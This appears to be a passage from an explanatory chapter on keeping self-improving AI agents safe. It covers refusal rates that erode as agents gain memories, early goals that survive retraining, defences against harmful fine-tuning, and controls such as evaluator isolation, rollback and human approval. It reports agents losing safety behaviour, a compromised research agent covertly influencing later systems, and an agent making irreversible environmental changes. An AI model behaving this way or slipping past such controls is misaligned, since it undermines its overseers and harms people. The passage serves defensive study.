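The stakes are higher when the agent works on AI research. Sarma and colleagues point out that research agents inside laboratories have a trusted employee's access to sensitive code, data and models, and that someone who compromised one could subtly influence later AI systems. An evaluator that such an agent can reach also needs protecting.

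### Safety behaviour that wears away

An agent can become less safe even when nothing in its training rewards unsafe behaviour. In 2025, Shuai Shao and colleagues introduced the term "misevolution" for harmful changes that arise as agents improve themselves, and looked for them in updates to models, memories, tools and workflows. In one experiment, a coding agent that accumulated memories of its past work became much less likely to refuse harmful requests. Its weights had not changed, so a safety test of the underlying model would not have revealed the problem.

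Small losses are also easy to miss one at a time. Suppose an agent initially refuses 99% of harmful requests, and a rule rejects any update that lowers this rate by more than one percentage point from the previous version. Forty updates could bring the rate down to 59% without breaking the rule. A test with 200 requests has a standard error of about 0.7 points at the start, so it could hardly detect a one-point drop anyway. Comparing every version with the original agent solves this problem, because the accumulated loss becomes large enough to detect.

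Further training doesn't always erase what an agent learned earlier. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to find an object of a particular shape and colour in a maze, such as a red cross, then trained most of them to find a different object. Afterwards, they had 108 agents choose between objects in 276 pairs, many of which the agents had never encountered. The choices were mostly consistent. The researchers used some of each agent's choices to score the objects, and these scores correctly predicted the agent's preference in 89.73% of the remaining pairs.

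The agent kept its preferences from the first stage after the second, even when the second goal did not involve the same feature. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned much less about the new one. For example, an agent trained first on red crosses and then on black crosses could succeed in the second stage by continuing to look for crosses, so it would have little reason to learn about black. Reversing the order of the stages could change the final preferences considerably.

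These results suggest that both good behaviour and bad goals learned early may survive later updates. Safety training added at the end may also teach an agent less than the success rate suggests, if the agent can succeed using old habits. Brown and Young also built a model with only a few variables that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. A similar model for larger systems would let developers predict the effect of an update before making it. So far, the evidence comes from small networks in simple mazes.

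### Making harmful fine-tuning difficult

MAML's machinery can also work in reverse, to find a starting point from which a few gradient steps achieve very little on a harmful task. Let $L_{\text{use}}$ be the loss on tasks the model should do well and $L_{\text{harm}}$ the loss on a task it shouldn't learn. In simplified form, the defender solves

$$\min_\theta\ L_{\text{use}}(\theta) - \lambda\,L_{\text{harm}}\big(\theta - \alpha\nabla L_{\text{harm}}(\theta)\big)$$

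The inner loop simulates someone fine-tuning the model for the harmful task. The minus sign makes the outer loop keep the harmful-task loss high after that fine-tuning, and $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between usefulness and protection. This is useful for models with public weights, because anyone can retrain them and easily remove ordinary refusals.

In 2022, Peter Henderson and colleagues, including Chelsea Finn of the original MAML paper, used this approach to make what they called self-destructing models. They trained a small language model to identify people's professions from their biographies, while making it hard to retrain it to identify their gender. The protection largely worked and did not harm the intended use. In 2024, Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues extended the idea to large language models with a method called TAR, and reported that its safeguards withstood hundreds of fine-tuning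 steps in their tests.

Xiangyu Qi and colleagues re-examined such safeguards in late 2024 and concluded that modest changes to the test conditions could make them look far weaker than the original evaluations had suggested. A defence trained against a particular set of simulated attacks may not protect against others.

A starting point that resists one training step may not resist several. In the two-armed bandit, one exact gradient step from $\theta = 3$ barely changes the agent's behaviour, but each step makes the next one larger, and after five steps the agent chooses arm B 87% of the time. If a defender wanted to keep the agent from learning to choose B, an outer loop that simulated only one step would wrongly count this start as a success. Slow initial progress makes misuse require more training, which has some value, but it doesn't make the harmful behaviour unreachable.

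This protection is also in tension with the purpose of a self-improving agent, which is to learn new things easily. The harmful task may share skills with useful ones. Protecting the weights does not prevent harmful changes to the agent's memory or code either.

### Limiting risk during adaptation

An agent may use unsafe policies while learning a safe one. A meta-objective that excludes the first $K$ episodes does not prevent this, because a robot could fall repeatedly during those episodes without affecting its score.

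Constrained meta-reinforcement learning adds a separate cost $C(\tau_h)$, such as the number of falls in episode $h$, and limits it throughout adaptation:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{h=K+1}^{H} G(\tau_h)\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[C(\tau_h)] \le d \ \text{ for } h = 1,\dots,H$$

The early episodes count towards the limit, though they still don't count towards the return, so the agent can explore only in ways that keep the expected cost below $d$. A common way to solve such problems is to subtract a penalty for the cost from the return, raising the penalty when the cost exceeds the limit and lowering it when the cost is below the limit.

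If the limit applied to the average over 20 episodes and allowed 0.1 falls per episode, the agent could fall twice in its first episode and never again. Applying the limit to each episode rules that out in expectation, although an individual episode can still go badly. Any assurance also depends on the task distribution used in meta-training. A robot that learned to explore safely on dry floors may misjudge what is safe on wet ones. Where a single accident is unacceptable, designers need a separate mechanism that blocks any dangerous action the policy selects.

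### Controls around improvement loops

None of these training methods is reliable enough to use alone, so developers in 2026 also limit the self-improvement loop. They can keep the evaluator outside the agent's control, store earlier versions so they can undo changes, and require a person to approve important updates. Ren and colleagues note that changes to an agent's scaffold are usually faster to make and easier to reverse than changes to its model. That is a practical reason to try an improvement in the scaffold first.

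Rolling an agent back to an earlier version does not undo the changes it has made to its environment. In another experiment by Shah and colleagues, an agent learned continuously while it chopped down trees. The fewer trees were left, the more slowly they grew back. As the agent became better at chopping, it cleared almost all of them, and it took a long time to learn to leave some standing. When the researchers changed the rules so that trees could not return once all were gone, the agent drove them extinct. An update that could lead an agent to make irreversible changes therefore needs testing in a simulation or a restricted setting before release.

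A human reviewer can read a short change to a prompt but can't tell what a million altered weights do, and if an agent proposes hundreds of edits a day, no one can read them all carefully. Human approval is therefore most useful at a few points where the agent would gain a new resource or permission, such as internet access, more computing power, or the ability to change its own update procedure.

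In September 2026, OpenAI called for developers to prepare safety cases before frontier reinforcement-learning runs. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. Asking for one before training is sensible because an agent can do damage while it learns, especially if it has tools. It is also demanding because the developers can't yet test the finished agent. Much of the case therefore has to rest on the controls around the agent: what it can reach during training, who watches it, and what would make them stop the run.
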